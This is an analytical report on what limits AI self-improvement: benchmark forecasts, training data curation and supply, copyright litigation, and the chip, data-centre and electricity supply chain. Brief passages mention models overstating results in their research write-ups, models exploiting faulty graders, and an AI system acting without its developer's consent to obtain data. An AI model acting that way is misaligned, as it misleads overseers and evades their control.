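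Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes forecasts based on benchmarks, using these data and similar data from Google. An extrapolation from benchmark scores predicts that the best models of September 2026 can do tasks of 26.7 hours with 80% reliability. Naam derives a length of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work and about 9 minutes for Google, so the prediction is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a program can mark, while real research is messy.

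This weakens the case for a large acceleration more than it weakens METR's measurement. METR claims a doubling only for well-specified tasks and says the link to wider abilities is uncertain. Naam's lengths may also be too short, since some tasks that researchers give an agent are impossible or badly described, and nobody would complete 80% of them. But if agents still fail at more than half of afternoon-long jobs, people have to choose the jobs, check the results and redo many of them. OpenAI's research would then be short of reliable labour, and more chips for experiments would not fix that directly.

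According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

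Google DeepMind therefore had plenty of AI coding but no acceleration, which is what a bottleneck would produce. The bottleneck could be compute, since more of it helped Argon, or the people who steer those 88% of changes. The published figures do not separate the two. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The situation may have changed in the weeks after the October measurements, or the two statements may use different standards. Until Google DeepMind publishes new figures, those measurements are better evidence than a remark in an interview.

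### A test with a budget for experiments

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave models money for experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

Anthropic's agents had done far better on their safety problem with a roughly similar budget. But they had a score to raise and a rubric written by people, whereas inventing a new training method requires more judgement about which ideas to test. A few thousand dollars is also very little for a laboratory, and a larger budget might have helped. Still, people had already found a method that the models could have discovered, and the models mostly failed to do so. In this test, as in METR's account of Anthropic, AI's ability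 to do research without people was itself a limit.

Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. A laboratory that cannot trust such reports has to use more compute to rerun the experiments. Two newer models came closer but still did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI could have invented it.

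## Training data: what is scarce and who curates it

A laboratory needs data as well as chips to train a better model, and much of what researchers record as better algorithms is better data. For this reason, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, names "data and compute bottlenecks" as obstacles to recursive self-improvement. Mechanize sells training tasks to AI laboratories, so Barnett benefits if people think data are scarce, but he also knows what the laboratories are asking for.

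### Four kinds of data

| Kind of data | Where it comes from | What limits the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Public human text | People write web pages, books and code for their own reasons, and developers copy them | How much people have written |
| Licensed or private records | News archives, company codebases and chat logs build up as people work | The owners' consent, and privacy law |
| Expert demonstrations and gradings | Paid specialists write worked answers or score a model's answers | Wages, and the number of specialists |
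| Reinforcement-learning environments | Engineers build a task, the software it runs in and a grader | Whether anything can grade the result cheaply |

Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining on text gives a model its knowledge, and later training lets it use that knowledge. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argues that the field's other methods mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

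Training after pretraining can still add a great deal of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. That gain could have come from the tasks and graders used in reinforcement learning, but not from better text.

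### How curation works

Curators first collect the text. OpenWebText, a 2019 collection that imitates GPT-2's training data, contains only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 9 billion tokens. Most later public collections start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's copy of much of the web, and use software to separate each page's text from its menus and advertising.

Next, curators remove duplicates. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of short phrases that two pages share divided by the number of distinct phrases across both. If two pages have 100 distinct phrases between them and share 90, their similarity is 0.9 and the curator keeps only one page. Without this step, a press release that 500 sites had copied would appear in the training data 500 times.

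Then they grade the remaining pages and drop the worst. Early filters used simple rules, such as a minimum length. UltraFineWeb, a public collection from 2025, uses a classifier, a small model trained to predict which pages will improve a model that learns from them.

Finally, they decide how much of each kind of text to include. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a mix that favours software engineering and AI research over local news, general knowledge and law. The company tested it on 167 subjects. Magic's method needs about 1/120 of the compute to match the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting computer science papers, and 1/21 to match it on mathematics papers. These are the company's own figures, and they include the effect of changes to the network as well as the data. But a better network would probably help with both subjects, so much of the difference between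 the two figures is likely to come from the mix.

Practice tasks need curation too. If a model always or never solves a task, all its attempts earn the same reward, so comparing them teaches it nothing. Developers therefore look for tasks the model solves some of the time, and have to replace them as it improves.

### How much progress comes from data

Cunningham and colleagues cite Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) as the main argument that capabilities depend on data. Millidge compares two open models, Llama 2 and Qwen3, whose networks and training methods are practically identical. Qwen3 is far more capable, and Millidge attributes this almost entirely to its data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages and is probably better at recalling obscure ones, whereas Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions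 aimed at the skills that developers test.

Millidge admits to having no detailed evidence and proposes training old and new designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from. A year later, Patel and Han (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models using combinations of seven published designs, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, and seven public text collections from the same years. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, and the newest design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains overlap when measured this way, since a new design with new data was only about 15 times as efficient as an old design with old data, rather than the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give.

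The experiment supports Millidge's view, but only for small models. A run of 10²⁶ operations is ten million times as large as the experiment's runs. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. They also suspect that the main achievement of model design was to make large training runs possible. Their experiment measured progress with easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes medical papers and patents, did worse on these tests than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Data can therefore seem "better" partly because it resembles the test.

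Other researchers have found the same effect in full-sized models. They compared 56 language models on two popular tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. Newer models did much better than older ones trained with the same compute, but this advantage vanished after the researchers gave all the models the same extra practice on the kind of question in the tests.

This may also explain why Gundlach and colleagues could account for most past efficiency gains without considering data, since practice on exam questions does little to help a model predict ordinary text.

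If most progress comes from data, self-improvement could slow down once laboratories have filtered their text as well as they can. Cunningham and colleagues say filtering appears to be a one-time boost. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Patel and Han, observes that much of this progress looks like something automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing them. Filtering would then be among the easier parts of AI research to automate, and its gains would come faster for a while but run out sooner.

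### The stock of human text

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of public text written by humans at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. They expected the largest training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers trained models on more text than is optimal. According to Ilya Sutskever, who helped to found OpenAI, "peak data" has already arrived, and OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes a similar claim by Elon Musk.

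How soon a laboratory reaches the limit depends mostly on the size of the models it trains. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens.

The Chinchilla rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained that way would need a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations to use all 300 trillion tokens, far above the 10²⁶ that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. But laboratories often train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han write that frontier models are trained on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as under the Chinchilla rule. At that extreme, a run of 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations would use the whole stock, and a run of 10²⁶ would use about 180 trillion tokens. A laboratory short of text could train a larger model on less of it, but would pay more each time it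 ran the model.

A shortage of text should make pretraining loss level off. OpenAI's nearly did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but it has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, which is strong evidence that laboratories had not run out of useful text by 2025. Raschka expects further gains from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data.

The record rests on a small sample of code, so it provides little evidence about other subjects. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

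The supply of text also limits larger training runs more than it limits self-improvement on a fixed number of chips, because a laboratory that cannot enlarge its training runs can reuse the same text for each new model.

### Getting more from the same text

Villalobos and colleagues expected that synthetic data, learning from other data-rich fields, and more efficient use of data might keep progress going. Results since then suggest they were largely right, though most of these methods require extra compute.

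In a tiny experiment, researchers at Stanford tested how much a model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With the usual training recipe, performance stopped improving beyond about 600 million parameters, because the models memorised the text instead of learning from it. The researchers estimated that much stronger safeguards against memorising, combined with averaging the predictions of several models, would let a developer use more compute to get the same result from about a fifth of the data.

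*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes a way to make new text from relations between existing documents, such as the paper that introduced the Transformer and a program that implements it. The researchers find pairs of related documents, train a model to write the second from the first, and use it to generate new documents from the whole collection. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens of real and synthetic text, and compared it with a model trained on repeated real text with the same compute. The model trained with synthetic text performed better, and achieved a significant part of the improvement that the researchers got from 20 times as much real text. The method used no stronger model, so the gain came from information in the real text that ordinary training had missed.

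A simpler method is to have a model rewrite web pages, for example as questions and answers. Datology AI, which sells data curation, reports that its rewritten text clearly outperforms the best public collections, and that making good synthetic text is hard.

Models can also write their own practice tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues started with a small coding model and no tasks written by people. The model wrote short programs and turned them into puzzles, such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that would produce a given output. It then tried to solve the puzzles, and a computer checked its answers by running the programs. The model received no reward for writing puzzles it always or never solved. For the rest, it received more reward the less often it solved them. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1%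 on mathematics tests, although it had practised only on code.

The gain in mathematics may be less impressive than it looks. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model from the same Qwen family at random, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Some of the improvement in *Absolute Zero* could therefore come from knowledge that the model already had from pretraining but had not been using. *Absolute Zero* does show that a model can run such a loop without human tasks, but not how far the loop can go.

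### When a model's own output makes it worse

Training a model on its own output can also degrade it, because generated text tends to leave out rare things. If a fact appears on one page in a thousand and a model writes a thousand pages with the same frequencies, there is a 37% chance that no page mentions the fact. If none does, a successor trained only on those pages cannot learn it. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on text from the previous one. The models gradually lost the rare parts of the original text, and their output became more uniform.

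Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year that the damage depends on throwing the old data away. In a simple statistical model, if each generation trains only on output from the one before, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times as large. If developers keep all the earlier data and add the new output, the error after n generations is at most

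1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original error. After ten generations that is 1.55, and it never exceeds 1.64. Laboratories keep their human text, so they are in the second situation, and the gradual collapse in the *Nature* paper is not a good forecast for them.

The kind of text a model generates also matters. Kang and colleagues (2025) found that training on rephrased web pages did not make models worse, but training on textbooks a model wrote from scratch did when they formed a large share of the data. A rephrased page keeps the information a person put in it, while a model writing a textbook has to rely on what it learned in training, including its mistakes.

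A check from outside the model can add information the model lacks. When a computer runs a program, for example, the result is correct even if the model predicted something else. Without such a check, self-training can only rearrange information already in the model or repeat its errors. A faulty check is also risky, because the model will learn to exploit the fault.

### Progress where answers can be checked

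Checking a mathematical proof or a computer program costs little, but judging a business plan or a choice of research topic can take an expert's time and sometimes years of waiting for the outcome. Suppose a developer has 10,000 practice tasks and the model attempts each one 100 times. If an expert paid $100 an hour spends 15 minutes on each attempt, grading costs $25 million. If a program could check the attempts instead, grading would cost a tiny fraction of that.

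Developers can reduce the cost by paying experts for a few thousand gradings and training a second model to imitate them. They already have to do something similar because, as Kaplan notes, reinforcement learning teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless as well as to write code. But a model trained this way learns to produce answers that the second model grades highly, including those it grades highly by mistake.

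Self-improvement may therefore be faster in mathematics and code than in areas where checking a result requires human judgment or waiting for events. Some evidence suggests this. Epoch AI examined whether progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, and found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI says one possible explanation is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

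AI research lies between the two. It is easy to check whether training code runs faster, but checking a new training method requires an experiment. If each attempt in the example above needed $1,000 of compute instead of an expert, the total cost would be $1 billion. A laboratory that wants its models to practise research therefore has to use experimental compute to produce the data. This makes the shortage of data partly a shortage of chips, which gives more power to whoever controls the chips.

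Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful about this later-stage data than about pretraining text. They think the supply can probably grow with demand and that AI systems could help design training environments. Millidge argues instead that if developers have to pay experts to cover every skill by hand, their models still lack an ability to learn that a general intelligence would need. He thinks adding skills one at a time is slow, expensive and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. The two views differ mainly on whether practice on checkable tasks improves a model's performance on other work. *Absolute Zero* found that practice with code helped with mathematics, but both have checkable answers, so the result doesn't show whether practice also helps with work that lacks them.

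### Laboratories and their suppliers

The laboratories themselves hold some of the most useful private data. Every day, millions of people give their models real tasks, correct the answers and show whether the code worked. OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, and Anthropic adopted a similar policy for Claude in 2025. Business customers usually keep their data out of training. Apart from privacy law, outsiders have few ways to keep these logs from the company that collects them.

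Expert data and environments come largely from specialist companies. Millidge estimates that two of the largest, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of about $1 billion in 2025, most of it from large AI laboratories. The laboratories use such companies to pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and show their reasoning. The environments include exact copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, in which a model can practise shopping or booking a room. In September 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Millidge thinks spending on data labelling is well below spending on compute but may be growing at a similar rate. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much they spend on data, and Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates.

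Data labelling is not a choke point, because a company that recruits experts over the internet needs little equipment, and both its customers and its experts can switch to a competitor. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion. Reuters reported that Google, which had been one of Scale's biggest customers, planned to leave. OpenAI also wound down its work with the company.

The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also forbid customers to use model output to develop competing models. This matters because answers from a stronger model are a cheap replacement for expert demonstrations. The ban is hard to enforce because it is rarely possible to tell from a text which model wrote it. The companies therefore also hide much of their models' reasoning and close suspicious accounts, partly in response to Chinese laboratories that they accuse of copying. The ban restricts leading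 laboratories less than others because they can train on their own models' output.

### Publishers, licences and lawsuits

Publishers and platforms can sell access to their text or sue over copies. Reddit agreed in 2024 to let Google train on its posts for about $60 million a year, Reuters reported. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI that year was worth more than $250 million over five years, and that Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. These sums are small compared with the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024. The low prices suggest that no single archive is essential, though they may also be low because the laboratories had already copied so much text without paying.

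American courts have not settled whether developers need a licence to train on copyrighted work. The law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), two district court rulings of June 2025 depended on the facts before each court. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge accepted training on books as fair use but not Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm, but suggested that large numbers of competing AI-written works could count as harm in another case.

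Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The settlement is better evidence of the price of piracy than of the price of training, since the judge had already ruled that the training was lawful. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) nevertheless calls it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material.

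The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. In September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal search engine on Thomson Reuters' summaries of points of law, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Ross had closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. Mills reads the decision to mean that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writing for a group that represents copyright owners, also thinks it threatens the makers of chatbots. But the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.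 Ross had built a direct competitor to the product it copied, while a general chatbot is less clearly one. Lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning soon.

The most important pending case is the one that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling at the start of November 2026. If the publishers won on every work and the court treated each one separately, even the minimum legal damages of $750 a work would total $8.1 billion. That outcome is unlikely. The US government supports the developers and has told the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.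 A defeat for the developers would still hurt smaller companies most, because the largest laboratories can afford settlements and licences.

### Withholding data compared with withholding chips

A laboratory can do about half as much training the day after a cloud company takes back half of its accelerators, but if a publisher ends a licence, the laboratory may still have the text, and its models keep what they have learned. Anthropic agreed in the *Bartz* settlement to destroy its pirated files, but did not have to retrain its models. Two laboratories can also train on copies of the same text at the same time, whereas they cannot both use the same accelerator at full capacity. Text does not wear out either, though some of it goes out of date.

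Owners have more power over data they have not yet released. In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare, whose network handles about a fifth of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites that joined it. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, claiming among other things that the company had bypassed technical protections. Such measures can keep new articles out of training sets, and a model trained without those articles will know less about recent events. That seems unlikely to slow AI research, which depends far more on code, mathematics and experiments.

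The data most needed for self-improvement are the hardest to withhold from an AI laboratory. The laboratory already has the public text, collects its own logs, and can use its models and chips to make practice tasks. An AI system acting without its developer's consent would lack the logs and expert data unless it stole them, but it could download large public text collections for free. In both cases, withholding data would make some skills slower and more expensive to acquire, while a shortage of chips would limit the total amount of training and practice.

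## Who controls chips, data centres and electricity

A laboratory depends on several companies for the accelerators it uses to train models. A Dutch company builds the machines that print the chips' circuits, a Taiwanese company manufactures the chips to an American company's design, and another American company usually owns them and rents them to the laboratory. Any of these companies could refuse to do its part. The laboratory would notice some refusals the same day and others only after years.

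### From the lithography machine to the finished chip

Manufacturers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which projects a pattern onto silicon using very short-wavelength light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. ASML can build about 65 of its standard EUV machines this year. It plans to increase that capacity by 30% for 2027, to about 85 machines, and is considering another 30% for 2028, to about 110 (ASML, 2026). In October the company warned that even this would not fully meet demand, as Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*. Customers already want to secure orders for 2030, Shilov (2026) writes in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*.

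The Dutch government licenses exports of these machines. The United States also has influence over the exports because the machines contain American parts, including a light source that ASML makes in San Diego.

An EUV machine works for many years, so a manufacturer that could no longer buy them would keep using the ones it had. But it would still need ASML's engineers and spare parts, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML therefore has power over existing factories as well as over the supply of new machines.

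Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, in Taiwan, does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. New factories take years to build. TSMC started building its first advanced plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines, but chip designers who switched to either company would have to adapt their designs to a different manufacturing process. Taiwan's government has legal power over TSMC, and in practice so does the United States, because it can restrict what factories make with American tools and software.

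The most expensive part of an accelerator is its high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory, and SK Hynix sold more than half of it in 2025. None of the three could cut off the supply alone, but while all of them are short of capacity, any two would struggle to replace the third. In December 2025 a Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

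TSMC then joins the memory and the processor in a single package. It raised its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, but packaging still limited production in 2025. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and of high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12% of the supply of advanced processors.

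On those figures, AI companies could get roughly eight times as many processors as they do now by outbidding phone and laptop makers, before total world output limited them. So for now, fabrication limits AI less than memory and packaging do. That could change within a few years, because packaging capacity nearly quintupled in two years, while ASML plans to grow by 30% a year. The memory and fabrication shortages are also connected, because new memory factories need lithography machines too.

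### Nvidia and its rivals

Nvidia designed 65.5% of the AI computing power that the five leading chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google's chips made up about 22%, AMD's and Amazon's about 5% each, and Huawei's about 3%. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and 93% of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*.

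Shipments of Google's TPUs are growing about as quickly. Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Google's total for the last quarter of 2025 was 976,000. The whole market also doubled over those three quarters if it kept to its recent trend, so Google's share may still be a little over a fifth.

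The bigger change is that Google, which built TPUs mainly for itself, now supplies them to other laboratories on a large scale. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two investment firms plan to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts. Broadcom's chief executive considers the newest TPU at least comparable to Nvidia's latest GPU, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

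Chip fabrication is more of a choke point than chip design. If Nvidia stopped selling accelerators, the shock would be enormous, but it would free a great deal of capacity at TSMC and the memory makers, which Google, Amazon and AMD could gradually take over. If TSMC stopped production, all four designers would have almost no one else to make their chips.

### Who owns the world's AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's compute is TPUs. Meta owned about a tenth.

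Of the AI compute sold since 2022, 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares are based on where the chips are, while the 71% is based on who owns them. An American company's data centre in Finland therefore counts towards the 71% but not the 72%, and its owner still has to obey American law.

AI laboratories often use chips that other companies own. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, although Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

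| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | SpaceX |

These are Epoch AI's central estimates, and some are very uncertain. Google DeepMind's true figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together, the five accounted for about 6 million of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents then operating worldwide. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems for advertising and social media, or smaller companies' models.

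A laboratory can therefore grow faster than the world's supply of chips for a while by outbidding other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which the two leading laboratories start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. They have two fifths of the total after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they can hardly grow faster than chip production, and chip makers have more influence over how fast the laboratories grow.

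Growth in AI chip production has slowed. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, doubling every seven months. Since 2024, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, and now doubles every nine months. Even at this slower pace, the chips sold in the first nine months of 2026 would have provided about as much computing power as all the AI chips sold before them.

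Newer chips have improved more at running models than at raw arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If laboratories buy the same mix of chips, the number of AI agents they can use as researchers can grow faster than the compute available for those agents' experiments.

### How much one supplier could refuse Anthropic

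Anthropic uses at least three families of accelerators: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. This should make its chip supply harder to cut off than that of most laboratories.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, one Amazon campus in Indiana held Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s for Anthropic. That was about two fifths of the compute Anthropic used. Anthropic would have lost at least that much immediately if Amazon had shut it out. If Nvidia had refused to let any cloud company use new GPUs for Anthropic, the company would have kept its existing compute and continued to receive Trainium chips and TPUs. Because Amazon owned the data centre, it had more power over Anthropic than Nvidia did, even though it supplies only about 5% of the world's new AI compute.

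Anthropic has since found more suppliers. In April 2026 it signed large expansion deals with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier. It then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, from SpaceX, which runs a competing laboratory. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, which added a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

Replacing a supplier in a hurry is expensive. Anthropic is paying SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second data centre, Colossus 2. If the full sum were for Colossus 1 alone, it would come to about $5.70 an hour for each H100 equivalent, nearly three times the $2 assumed in the earlier examples. Anthropic can afford such prices for now. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI.

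Moving between chip families also takes work, because engineers write the lowest layer of code for one kind of chip. AI systems now write such code well, so self-improvement should make laboratories less dependent on any one chip designer.

This variety of suppliers helps much less further up the supply chain. TSMC makes Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and all three need memory from the same few companies. American law also applies to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and SpaceX. A chip designer acting alone could make Anthropic's compute more expensive and delay it by some months, but TSMC or the United States government could stop nearly all of its new supply.

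### Stock and flow

Most of the choke points affect only the supply of new accelerators. A laboratory that receives no new chips can still move the ones it already has from serving customers to research.

Suppose a laboratory has a million accelerators and uses half for research and training and half to serve customers, roughly OpenAI's split in 2025. If its suppliers then refuse to provide more, it can still increase its compute for research and training by 20% by moving 100,000 accelerators from customer use, which reduces its compute for customers by 20%.

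That gain is small compared with normal growth. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, new chips would have given it 20% more research compute in about seven weeks anyway.

| Share of the fleet moved to research | Research compute afterwards | Time until normal growth would have passed it |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 600,000 | 7 weeks |
| A quarter | 750,000 | 15 weeks |
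| Half (all customer service ends) | 1,000,000 | 26 weeks |

The laboratory can therefore hide the effect of the refusal for at most half a year, and only by giving up all its income from customers. It might do so in an emergency, or in a race it expected to win within months. A laboratory whose fleet grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, would gain about ten weeks by moving a tenth of its fleet away from serving customers, and nearly nine months by moving half.

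The laboratory would fall behind normal growth, but it could go on doing research with its 600,000 accelerators for years. The median time from an AI chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI. If experimental compute limits the pace of research, and the moved chips all run experiments in proportion, the limit rises by 20% and then stays there.

Better software can also free some of the chips. If the laboratory could serve its customers with half the chips it now uses for them, it could move a quarter of its fleet to research without turning anyone away.

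If TSMC stopped making AI processors today, laboratories would keep receiving new accelerators for roughly four to seven months, or longer if Nvidia had chips in storage. TSMC makes a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before shipping. Installing the chips in a data centre then takes from a few weeks to three months.

| Stage and main suppliers | Choke point? | States with the most legal power | When a laboratory would notice a refusal |
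|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography: ASML | Yes | Netherlands, United States | After years, unless ASML also stopped servicing machines |
| Fabrication: TSMC | Yes | Taiwan, United States | After 4 to 7 months |
| High-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Only if they act together | South Korea, United States | After 2 to 5 months |
| Packaging: mainly TSMC | Yes | Taiwan, United States | After 2 to 5 months |
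| Chip design: Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | No | United States | After up to 3 months |
| Data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | For laboratories that rent | United States, host country | The same day |
| Electricity: local utilities | For single sites | National, state and local governments | The same day for existing sites |

The companies at the top of the table are the hardest to replace, but their actions would take the longest to have an effect. They could limit how many chips the world eventually has, but could do almost nothing to stop a training run that has already started. Only the data centre's owner, its electricity supplier or a government with authority over either could stop one. OpenAI and Anthropic usually use data centres owned by other companies, although contracts limit what those owners may do. Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the chips their laboratories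 use, so no private chip company can take those chips away.

China has a separate supply chain, in which Huawei makes accelerators without TSMC, but its output is small so far. Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Export rules are one reason for the small output, and they seem to restrict Huawei most at the memory stage.

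### Electricity

The largest data centres need a lot of electricity. An accelerator chip draws about one kilowatt, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. A data centre with a million accelerators would therefore need about 2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

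The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice as much as in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that the agency sees delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and developers will not build all of them.

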